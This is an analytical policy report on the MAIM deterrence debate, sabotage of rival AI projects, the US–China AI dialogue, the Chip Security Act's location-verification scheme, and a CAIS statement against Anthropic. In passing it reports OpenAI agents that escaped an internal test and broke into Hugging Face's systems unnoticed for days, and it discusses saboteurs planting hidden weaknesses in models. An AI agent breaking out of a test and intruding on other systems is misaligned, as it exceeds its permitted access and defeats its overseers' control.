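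Hendrycks and Khoja say that if waiting for a recursion turns out to be too late, inspections could support earlier red lines with wider margins. This brings them fairly close to MIRI on method, but MIRI's line would stop frontier AI development, and Hendrycks wants most of it to continue. The critics are more convincing about the recursion line as it stands. Vague limits can work, but this one will become harder to apply as companies automate more of their research, unless governments agree on how much a human has to do.

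### Time to react

AI Frontiers raises the possibility of a "fast takeoff", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a jump to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. A rival would have no time to detect it, let alone stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, recursive self-improvement takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time.

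That may be true if a recursion takes years, but one that takes months would leave little time. Suppose it takes two months to notice and confirm a recursion, and another month for leaders to decide on a response and issue a warning. If the recursion takes two years, they have 21 months left to act. If it takes six months, they have three, and they need to fit several rounds of sabotage into that time, with a pause after each so that the rival can back down. If it takes six weeks, it ends before they have confirmed that it is happening.

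In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, expects superintelligence to come much more slowly, through many small steps and at different times in different fields. He thinks some subjects, such as biology and strategic decision-making, are too complicated for extra intelligence to produce quick results. Even where AI makes discoveries, people will have to validate them and build factories. There would then be no single moment when one country could dominate the others, and so no good moment to attack it.

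Slow progress could still lead to domination. A country that moved through Mazarr's small steps much faster than its rival could build up an enormous lead, and a recursion could let it do that. Mazarr also admits that governments might attack because they wrongly believed a sudden change was coming.

So MAIM works only within a range of speeds. Delaney explains that if progress is too fast, China won't notice in time, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead for China to fear. He, Hendrycks and Khoja all expect a speed in between. Nobody has ever observed a recursion, so relying on a forecast of how long one takes would be risky, even though they may well be right.

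### Ending a project or only delaying it

Strategists distinguish two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial convinces a state that its plan will fail, for example by arming the neighbour it wants to invade. Deterrence by punishment convinces the state that it will be worse off even if the plan succeeds, for example by threatening economic sanctions. Denial is usually less likely to escalate. MAIM begins as denial because it first threatens the AI project itself.

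MIRI doubts that sabotage can hold back AI development for long. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier version. Destroying the hardware is also difficult. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips vary in type and belong to various organizations, whose staff could cut the power before an attack spread very far. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

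Abecassis also has some evidence from tabletop exercises, in which people play the roles of governments in an imagined crisis. The American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects slowed but continued. He hadn't seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and players know only as much about the effects of sabotage as the people who designed the game.

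Two good points favor deterrence by sabotage. The Hugging Face attack suggests that breaking into an AI company's systems may not be the hard part, since OpenAI took days to notice that its own agents had done it. Delaney suggests that saboteurs could plant a hidden weakness in a model, or merely claim that they had. This could work even if the training run succeeded, because generals who didn't trust the model would hesitate to use it to dominate the world.

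Delaney's most drastic example is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which could destroy electronics across much of the United States and set AI back by years. But MAIM is supposed to prevent a war between nuclear powers, so it can't rely on such an attack.

The RAND critics, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, made a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a country loses its project whether it obeys the threat and stops or carries on and is sabotaged, so it might as well try. This isn't quite right, because a country that is sabotaged has also wasted a lot of money and may face further attacks. But the objection is strong if the country's rivals will never do more than ruin the project.

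Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. If a rival were determined to build it at any cost, escalating sabotage would show the rival how worried other countries were, push it towards less dangerous methods, and make it spend resources on defence. If the rival still refused to negotiate, everyone would know that its intentions were hostile.

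These benefits all seem real, but they amount to a smaller claim than the original one. *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, a forum post that presented the strategy, describes a situation where "no power dares attempt an outright grab for strategic monopoly". In the reply, a power does attempt it, and its rivals make the attempt slower and more expensive. Hendrycks and Khoja add that in practice they don't believe a state would go ahead if it expected such a strong response. Their argument then depends on how strong the response would be, and the critics are probably right that sabotage alone will usually cause only a delay. A delay of six months could still be very valuable to people trying to make AI safe. But MAIM would need the more dangerous threats at the top of the escalation ladder to deter a government that hopes to dominate the world.

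### The risk of war

The RAND critics' greatest worry was that two countries trying to follow MAIM would study each other's AI projects with an intensity "verging on paranoia". They predicted a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr quotes. AI Frontiers describes how this could lead to war. American leaders might think that China will attack if it believes the United States is close to superintelligence, so they should attack first. Chinese leaders can follow the same reasoning and know that the Americans can too, which gives each side another reason to hurry.

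Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description fits a bid for total dominance much better. They also argue that the danger could be worse without MAIM, because a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it saw no hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

This is a reasonable moral argument, but it does little to ease fears of escalation. The country under attack will decide how to respond, and its leaders are unlikely to agree that they started the conflict.

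The comparison with a world without MAIM is more important. *Against racing to AGI* treats escalation as a serious drawback of deterrence and expects any such regime to be temporary, because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. But it also finds that an unrestrained race makes escalation more likely, and that deterrence could allow more time for technical work on safety. Critics who reject MAIM because of the risk of war therefore also need to show that there is a safer alternative.

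Wildeford and Delaney make the opposite complaint, that the threat of sabotage may be too weak because the saboteur can be deterred too. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use a very similar American threat as their example of a vague red line that works. That example weakens their case for sabotage, because if the threat is frightening enough to protect the power grid, it might protect data centres as well, and China would not dare to sabotage them.

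Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the other's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very fast. They add that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where many people already fear a war between the two countries.

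### Resilience as an alternative

Mazarr proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would watch foreign projects closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would make itself harder to hurt by protecting its infrastructure, improving its cybersecurity, and hiding, dispersing and hardening its data centres. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down. They also want a more resilient AI industry, along with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

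Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. In his view, peace lasted because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, so each could safely wait. MAIM would require both sides to stay vulnerable and be ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, warn that heavy protection for AI projects could itself be provocative. Who is right depends mainly on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. If it comes gradually, as Mazarr predicts, hardened data centres reassure their owner without posing much of a threat to anyone else. If it comes through a recursion lasting a few months, a hardened data centre is the ideal place to run one, so rivals would be right to worry. Mazarr admits that promises alone wouldn't overcome the distrust between the two countries.

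His strategy also does less than MAIM about rogue AI. It includes work on keeping AI under control, but a country could make its data centres very resilient and still lose control of the AI running inside them. MAIM would at least discourage intelligence recursions.

Delaney thinks the choice between MAIM and an unopposed American lead depends partly on how bad a nuclear war would be and how likely researchers are to solve alignment without a long delay. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Someone who thinks it is nearly impossible to solve without a delay might accept some military strikes to get one, while someone who thinks it is fairly easy should be much less willing to risk a war. People also disagree about how much worse a future shared with China would be than one dominated by the United States, and the arguments about red lines and spies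 can't settle any of these questions.

### Prediction or recommendation

Hendrycks and his co-authors were both predicting that countries would behave this way and recommending it, though Wildeford and Delaney found it unclear which they were doing. Critics of one claim and defenders of the other have sometimes seemed to be arguing about different things. The two claims are independent, so a government could think MAIM unlikely and still want to bring it about.

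Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI among people who work in the industry. Delaney takes the prediction more seriously and tries to put a number on it. He breaks it into three steps and makes a personal estimate of each:

- China comes to expect that it would lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence (70%).
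- If so, China delays American AI development by at least six months through sabotage or attacks (60%).
- If both of these happen, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of the whole sequence, which ends in a settlement. The chance that the first two steps happen is 42%, so there is also about a 17% chance that China attacks successfully and the United States does not back down. That would not always lead to a major war, since the United States might just rebuild. These estimates are very rough, but anyone who recommends MAIM should give the 17% as much attention as the 25%.

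The first step may not have happened yet. According to Mazarr, most reports say that Chinese experts do not see a moment of serious disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual, and think that putting AI to use and spreading open models matters as much as having the best one. Delaney likewise thinks that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to build it. These are all Western accounts of Chinese opinion, and a worried government might not say so. But they are better evidence than Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that we should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to the danger as American ones.

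In April 2025, MIRI asked why, apart from export controls, nobody had yet seen countries threatening or sabotaging one another's AI projects. One possible answer is that governments didn't believe superintelligence was close. Another is that sabotage had happened and the victims took it for a software fault. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that no sabotage has happened, though secret sabotage wouldn't show that deterrence works.

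### The US–China dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios and Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November.

Hendrycks and Khoja had predicted that deterrence would lead to cooperation, because rivals who could hurt each other would prefer talks to a race. The dialogue is consistent with this prediction, but it's equally consistent with Mazarr's view that countries can build confidence without threatening each other, and with the simpler explanation that AI systems breaking into other people's computers over the summer had alarmed both governments.

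The incident channel could be useful whichever explanation is right. If AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese company, the American government could explain that they had escaped from a test and that its own hackers weren't involved. If China believed the explanation, it would be less likely to retaliate over the kind of false alarm that worries the critics. The dialogue also gives the two governments somewhere to discuss the red lines that MAIM needs and doesn't yet have. But to see what is running in each other's data centres, they would still need inspections, better spies or some way of tracking the chips.

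## The Action Fund's federal programme and the Chip Security Act

Since at least March 2025, the Action Fund has been asking the federal government to track exported AI chips. The Trump administration was then collecting public comments for its AI Action Plan, a statement of federal policy on AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* came out the same month, and the Action Fund organized its comments around the strategy's three parts: nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness.

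### What the Action Fund asked the White House for

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI* lists requests under each part:

- Nonproliferation: The government should strengthen export controls on AI chips and enforce them better. It should require location verification for advanced chips and set up a full system of licences and notifications for exporting them. It might also turn the AI Safety Institute, a federal body that studies the dangers of AI models, towards enforcing export controls.
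- Deterrence: Intelligence agencies should learn more about frontier AI in other countries, and the United States should develop the offensive cyber abilities it would need to deter dangerous projects. American companies that develop frontier models should report more to the government.
- Competitiveness: The country should make more AI chips at home, make it easier for the best AI researchers to immigrate, and secure its supply of drones and robots.

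The idea about the AI Safety Institute, which the Action Fund suggested only as a possibility, is the oddest of these. The institute's staff could perhaps have helped catch smugglers, but anyone who moved to export enforcement would have stopped studying whether models might deceive their developers or escape from them. The administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year.

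Reports from developers would probably do more to prevent accidents and rogue AI than anything else on the list, even though the request for them comes under deterrence. A government that hears early about a model's new abilities has a chance to step in before something goes wrong. How much that would help depends on what companies have to report.

### The four published priorities

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Action Fund Policy Priorities* covers similar topics under four headings. The last column of the table below compares these headings with the four sources of risk identified in 2023.

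| Priority | Main requests | Source of risk it mostly answers |
|---|---|---|
| American leadership in making AI chips | Federal money, skilled immigration, faster permits | None directly, though it would help the United States in an AI race |
| Compute security | Better export enforcement, a chip registry, chips that stop working in forbidden countries | Malicious use, and China's progress in an AI race |
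| Preventing malicious use | Safeguards, protection for whistleblowers, reports from AI providers on who their customers are | Malicious use |
| Global cooperation | Leading the network of national AI safety institutes, coordinating chip controls, setting standards | AI race |

The Action Fund wants more chips made in the United States because American AI companies depend almost entirely on Taiwanese factories. China invests heavily in its own factories every year, so if it invaded Taiwan, it could keep building AI while the American supply of chips collapsed. Factories in the United States would reduce this danger, although they might also give the country less reason to defend Taiwan.

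None of the four headings mentions organizational accidents or rogue AI, but some of the requests would help with both. One would let an engineer tell the government that her company is ignoring a dangerous test result without losing her job, whether the danger came from careless managers or from the model itself. Reports about customers would help much less, since a company can lose control of a model during an internal test, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

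The Action Fund also asks for "robust measures to mitigate national security risks", a phrase broad enough to cover many different policies. It doesn't mention outside audits or a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, although it sought both in California through SB 1047.

### Building a coalition or joining the race

The headings may be missing because the Action Fund is building a coalition around national security. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act, the Action Fund's favourite bill, by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). The bill's backers include Tom Cotton, a very conservative Republican senator, and Elizabeth Warren, one of the most liberal Democrats. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish foreign policy institute, endorsed it, and the conservative Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* urged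 Congress to adopt it.

The policy could reduce the risks even if these allies don't share CAIS's fears. In their 2023 overview, Hendrycks and colleagues had already suggested export controls and limits built into hardware. A government that knows where the chips are could also more easily check whether a rival was keeping an agreement to slow down.

The other explanation is that the Action Fund has joined the race that CAIS warned about. It told the White House that the United States had a narrow window to "stay ahead in the race to build a world-changing technology". Its *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* says, under the heading "AI Chips Decide the AI Race", that the United States has 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15%. It adds that every chip sold to an adversary is one fewer for American firms. But American firms are also racing one another, and more chips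 will speed up that race.

The Action Fund explains in *Joining the ASAP Coalition* that it has also joined a campaign by two senators to make American science ten times faster by 2030. The campaign's aims include clean energy and protection against biological threats, and the Action Fund says it supports "responsible investments". But investment in AI and compute for chemistry will also help people build more capable AI in general.

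The coalition explanation fits the language and the chip controls well. It is less convincing for competitiveness, because Congress and the AI industry already wanted what the Action Fund asks for there. A large American lead wouldn't by itself produce the agreement to end the races, which the 2023 overview stressed. It also wouldn't necessarily make American companies more careful, since so far they have worried about each other at least as much as about China.

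### How many chips reach China

The Action Fund has published more on the Chip Security Act than on any other bill. The act is meant to catch chips that are legally exported to one country and then smuggled into another.

In its endorsement of the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced AI chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024. The number of chips matches the median estimate in a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That report gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, so smuggling is probably a big business, but its size is very uncertain.

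Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, disagrees. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that the authorities and the press had found only insignificant diversion compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). But investigators will always find less diversion than exists. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes an inquiry by the non-profit C4ADS that identified only $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving along smuggling routes. The same inquiry linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that American authorities are investigating for suspected smuggling. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

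Together, 140,000 smuggled chips could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 1047, in about three weeks, assuming each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In practice smugglers spread the chips among many buyers, so no single company is likely to have had that much computing power.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, nonproliferation was about keeping AI from rogue actors, but the Action Fund's case for the Chip Security Act is mostly about the Chinese armed forces, the surveillance of Uyghurs and American leadership, with briefer mentions of Russia and Iran. A terrorist who wants help with a virus needs access to only one capable model, which takes a few chips at most, so the bill does more about the AI race between states than about malicious use by small groups.

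### What the bill requires

Cotton introduced the bill on 8 May 2025, and a bipartisan group led by Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced a House version a week later. The original text, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have created these duties and powers:

- Within 180 days, the Commerce Department had to require location verification for every advanced AI chip before export.
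- Within the same 180 days, it had to make exporters report any credible information that a chip had moved, had gone to a different user or had suffered tampering.
- Within a year, the Commerce and Defense Departments had to study stronger methods, including ways to check what a chip is computing and to "modify the functionality" of smuggled ones. Commerce then had two years to require any methods it thought appropriate.
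- Commerce could check the location and ownership of exported chips itself, and keep a record of where each one was and who was using it.

Later versions gave the government and the companies more time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July of that year, extended the first 180 days to a year. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Laiba Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, compares the original with the text the House committee approved in March 2026. She is not the RAND critic of deterrence with the same surname. In June 2026 Huizenga offered another version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

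| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement takes effect | Within 180 days | Within a year | Within a year, after a report at 210 days and draft rules at 270 |
| What companies must be able to show | Where the chip is | Whether the chip has gone to a forbidden country | The same, so far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
| What companies must report | Credible information about diversion or tampering | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country | Commerce may require the same reports as in March |
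| Stronger methods | Study within one year, and Commerce must require what it chooses within two more | Study within two years, and Commerce may require them within two more | As in March |

If the president signed the March version in December 2026, companies might not have to secure their chips until December 2027, or use any improved method until the end of 2030. Rehman thinks advanced AI could arrive before then. Both dates are deadlines, though, so Commerce could act sooner.

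The March version is stricter than the original about when a company must report. Under the 2025 text, a company that heard nothing about its chips had nothing to report. The March text requires a report in that case, once the company has had a reasonable time to check or repair the system. The June amendment makes this optional again. It also lets Commerce waive the requirements, but only if they unduly burden American competitiveness, conflict with national security and leave the government unable to deal with competing foreign chips by other means. Congress must get 30 days' notice and a quantitative explanation.

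The amendment gives companies several ways to comply. Auditors can visit the data centre and count the chips. An American company, or another that Commerce trusts, can certify that it has kept continuous control of them. The chips can answer signals that show roughly where they are. Commerce can also approve other methods, or require different ones for different regions and companies.

Inspections suit a data centre that has no internet connection, but Rehman points out that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips before they arrive. The committee's text calls the inspections "periodic". Rehman wants random visits as well as scheduled ones, as in nuclear inspections. Commerce could fix this in its regulations without any change to the bill.

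### Finding a chip by timing a signal

The Action Fund prefers ping-based location verification. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer in a known place, sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the round trip took. The signature shows which chip answered, and because the number is random, nobody could have prepared the answer in advance.

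Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply comes back after 0.8 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 160 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 80 km from the server. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives a similar precision of 50 miles. The chip will usually be much closer, because cables rarely run in a straight line and the equipment at each end takes time to respond.

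An owner can delay the chip's answer, but this only makes the chip seem farther away. Adding 0.4 milliseconds brings the response time to 1.2 milliseconds, which proves only that the chip is within 120 km. The owner can't make the signal travel faster through the fibre, but a direct radio link would be quicker, because radio waves in air cover almost 300 km per millisecond. A careful designer would therefore treat an answer after 0.8 milliseconds as proof only that the chip is less than 120 km away.

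An exporter might want to know whether chips it sold to a company in Singapore are now in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A signal sent by fibre from a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds to reach Shenzhen and return. The exporter could accept any reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds, because the chip must then be within 1,000 km of the server, and no part of China is that close to Singapore. For chips sold to a data centre in northern Vietnam, which borders China, the exporter would need a nearer server and a more precise measurement.

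The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, criticized the 2025 version of the bill in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The paper reports the objection that owners could fool the system with proxies, virtual private networks or artificial delays. Those tricks would work against software that guesses a chip's location from its internet address, but they can't make a distant chip seem closer to a system that times the chip's response, because they delay that response.

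CSIS raises a better objection, which is that someone might break into the protected part of the chip. A smuggler who extracted the secret key could put it in a cheap device next to the landmark server, and the device would answer in the chip's place. If every chip has its own key, he would have to do this for each one, which would probably make smuggling much more expensive but might not stop a government.

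Missing answers are also hard to interpret. CSIS notes that big cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that doesn't answer may just be switched off. If a company had exported 500,000 chips and 2% were off during a check, 10,000 would fail to answer even if none had moved. The company could try again later and send inspectors to data centres where many chips stayed silent for weeks, which would make pings a cheap way to decide which ones to visit.

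### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). It also joined a letter, published by CCIA and other technology associations, asking Congress to have federal standards experts and the industry evaluate the mechanisms before requiring any of them.

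The Action Fund answers that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips and that Nvidia has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". It considers the industry's position a catch-22, because the associations want proof that tracking works on a global scale before anyone deploys it, and only deployment can provide that proof.

The Action Fund reads a little too much into Nvidia's remark, since a product can be feasible to develop and still be unreliable. But later evidence has mostly favoured the Action Fund. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private "yeah, of course we can do this". This is only Foster's account. Nvidia put nothing in writing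 and didn't respond to reporters' questions.

Nvidia's products are stronger evidence. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and estimates where each one is, partly from network delays. The software was optional, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, expected it to do little against smugglers, who would decline to use it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software at neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States and would inspect some sites itself. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is still fewer than the estimated number smuggled in 2024 alone.

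Cost doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle either. CSIS estimates that Nvidia would need a firmware update costing less than $1 million and 100 to 500 landmark servers costing $2.5–12.5 million a year. Spread over a million exported chips, these costs would come to at most $13.50 a chip in the first year, and each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Companies would also have to pay for audits, lawyers and staff to investigate alarms. Infobae reports that in September 2026 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found pinging to be the cheapest permitted option.

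CSIS also warned that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years, far longer than the bill's original 180-day deadline. That criticism was fair when the deadline might have forced companies to redesign hardware, but it is much weaker now that the deadline is a year and the June amendment says the bill does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips.

### Backdoors, kill switches and geofencing

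Nvidia says its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. The Action Fund says it doesn't want these either, and that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms.

This overstates what the bill does. The sentence the Action Fund quotes doesn't forbid mechanisms that would hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing makes a chip work only in certain places). It says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring them. Huizenga's amendment has nearly the same wording, and also preserves the Commerce Secretary's other enforcement powers. The original bill had no such sentence, and its study of ways to "modify the functionality" of smuggled chips could have led to a kill switch.

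The Action Fund's reply is harder to accept because its own priorities include support for building geofencing into chips so that they "become unusable if they end up in unauthorized countries", which is very close to a kill switch. The Action Fund may have changed its mind, or it may want geofencing eventually and be willing to settle for tracking now. Either position is reasonable, but it should say which one it holds, because a foreign buyer who reads both the reply and the priorities could easily conclude that tracking is only the first step.

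In 2025 Foster wanted to keep unlicensed chips from starting up, as PC Gamer reported in *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs*. He now says he will introduce a separate bill in 2027 requiring each advanced chip to check for a valid licence before going online.

One argument for being able to disable chips is that tracking can show that a chip is in Shenzhen but can't stop it from working there. Another is that disabling chips would be the closest thing yet to the international off-switch for AI that Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2023, which makes it the part of the chip programme most directly relevant to rogue AI. But a hacker who took control of such a switch could shut down everything in a data centre, including computing that hospitals and banks rely on. Foreign governments would also have to trust every future American president not to use it against them.

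The Action Fund has a better reply on spyware. A ping shows roughly where a chip is but not what it is computing, and operators already collect detailed data on each chip's temperature and power use. But the Action Fund overstates its case again when it says that companies would do the checking and that the bill "does not permit government surveillance". Both the original text and the June amendment would let Commerce check locations itself and record the user of every exported chip. The Action Fund supports this modest kind of surveillance elsewhere, since it wants a chip registry.

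### Trust in American chips

The most serious objection is that customers may not want chips the American government can track. CSIS compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s device that would have let American officials read encrypted messages. Foreign companies used the controversy to sell alternatives. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, but Nvidia denied building any. CSIS also notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying American F-35 fighters, partly because they worried about American control of the software.

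The Action Fund rejects the comparison with the Clipper chip because that device gave the government access to private messages and needed new hardware. It is right about these technical differences, but buyers can lose trust in a product for political reasons without studying how it works, and the F-35 example suggests that even allies do.

In Townhall, former congressman Todd Tiahrt makes a similar argument from experience and urges Congress to leave the measure out of the annual defence bill. In 1998 he voted for a defence bill that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and Congress took nearly 15 years to reform the rules. Tiahrt's example is a good warning against writing detailed technical rules into law. It fits the Chip Security Act alone less well, because buyers in approved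 countries would still get their chips and would only have to show that the chips were still there.

The Action Fund argues that tracking would increase exports. Without it, officials who worry about smuggling in Malaysia, for example, have to refuse shipments to honest Malaysian companies or accept that some chips will go to China. Tracking could let them approve more sales. Six companies made the same case in a letter to Congress, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, so the industry is not united against the bill. The bill's texts are consistent with this argument because they ask Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips with good security, but they don't require it to loosen any.

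The effect on trust depends on whether buyers have another supplier. The Action Fund says that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, can produce only 200,000 a year. That figure is out of date if Tiahrt is right that Huawei shipped 572,000 in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia's chips are still better, but Chinese companies are much closer to having a product for dissatisfied customers than the Action Fund assumes.

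Location tracking also doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in a foreign data centre over the internet, since a ping will correctly show that the chips never moved. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that in November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. This rule addresses remote rental but doesn't detect smuggled chips, so it complements location checks.

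### The bill's progress through Congress

By autumn 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two related measures. The AI Overwatch Act would limit sales of the best chips to China, and the Match Act would push allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. A former congressional staff member told Reuters that Nvidia was the biggest opponent of the Chip Security and AI Overwatch Acts (*Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access*, The Straits Times).

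The bills gained support in November for reasons mostly unrelated to the technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence reportedly suspected of working for China. He resigned and returned 11 days later. China called the spying allegation unfounded. The Democrats had just won control of Congress, and Hakeem Jeffries, in line to become Speaker of the House, promised to work to keep the chip measures in the defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The White House had commented on some of the measures without endorsing them.

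On 4 December Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include all three in the final defence bill. Her unnamed sources said that he was the last congressional leader whose approval the measures needed, and that the changes had been small. Negotiators had not yet released the text, and both houses still had to pass the bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act now has a very good chance of becoming law.

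According to Eastland, the bill is set to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the final text resembles the March and June versions, the Commerce Department could choose inspections and company certificates instead of location tracking.

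## The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS released a three-sentence statement accusing the company of helping to create the danger it warns about. The Action Fund was lobbying Congress about chips at the time.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, despite warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It accuses the company of using a reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject the company's attempt to gain power "in the name of the greater good".

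### Who organized it and who signed

In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS wrote that it had "today joined" a coalition in signing the statement, as if it were one signatory among many. In its newsletter later that month, it wrote that the statement "was led by CAIS". The newsletter's description is accurate. The statement's website gives CAIS email addresses for press and general enquiries, and Constantin (2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, also names CAIS as the organizer.

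The National counted at least 80 signatories at first, and CAIS later reported more than 1,000. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. David Krueger, who had the idea for the one-sentence format in 2023, also signed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement, were not among the roughly 90 people listed on the website.

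The signatories disagree about nearly everything else. Guillaume Verdon leads the accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, and Émile Torres is one of their most prominent critics. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, attributed their agreement to wording so vague that almost anyone could accept it. That seems only partly fair, because the statement makes several checkable claims about Anthropic, while the 2023 sentence made no claim about any company.

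### Whether Anthropic is racing

Anthropic has given the warning. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote on its website that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems". 512 Pixels reposted the passage in *Anthropic Calls for Pausing Frontier AI Development as It Files for IPO* (2026).

The evidence that Anthropic is pursuing it anyway comes largely from the company itself. According to Mint, Anthropic's filing for investors describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. People still supervise the research, so this figure doesn't show AI improving itself unaided. But Anthropic presents the cycle to investors as an advantage, so the company clearly wants more of it.

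It is harder to show that Anthropic is racing more than its rivals. CAIS says that by focusing on coding, Anthropic has advanced self-improvement "more aggressively than any other company". But OpenAI is also trying to automate AI research, and the two companies don't publish comparable measurements.

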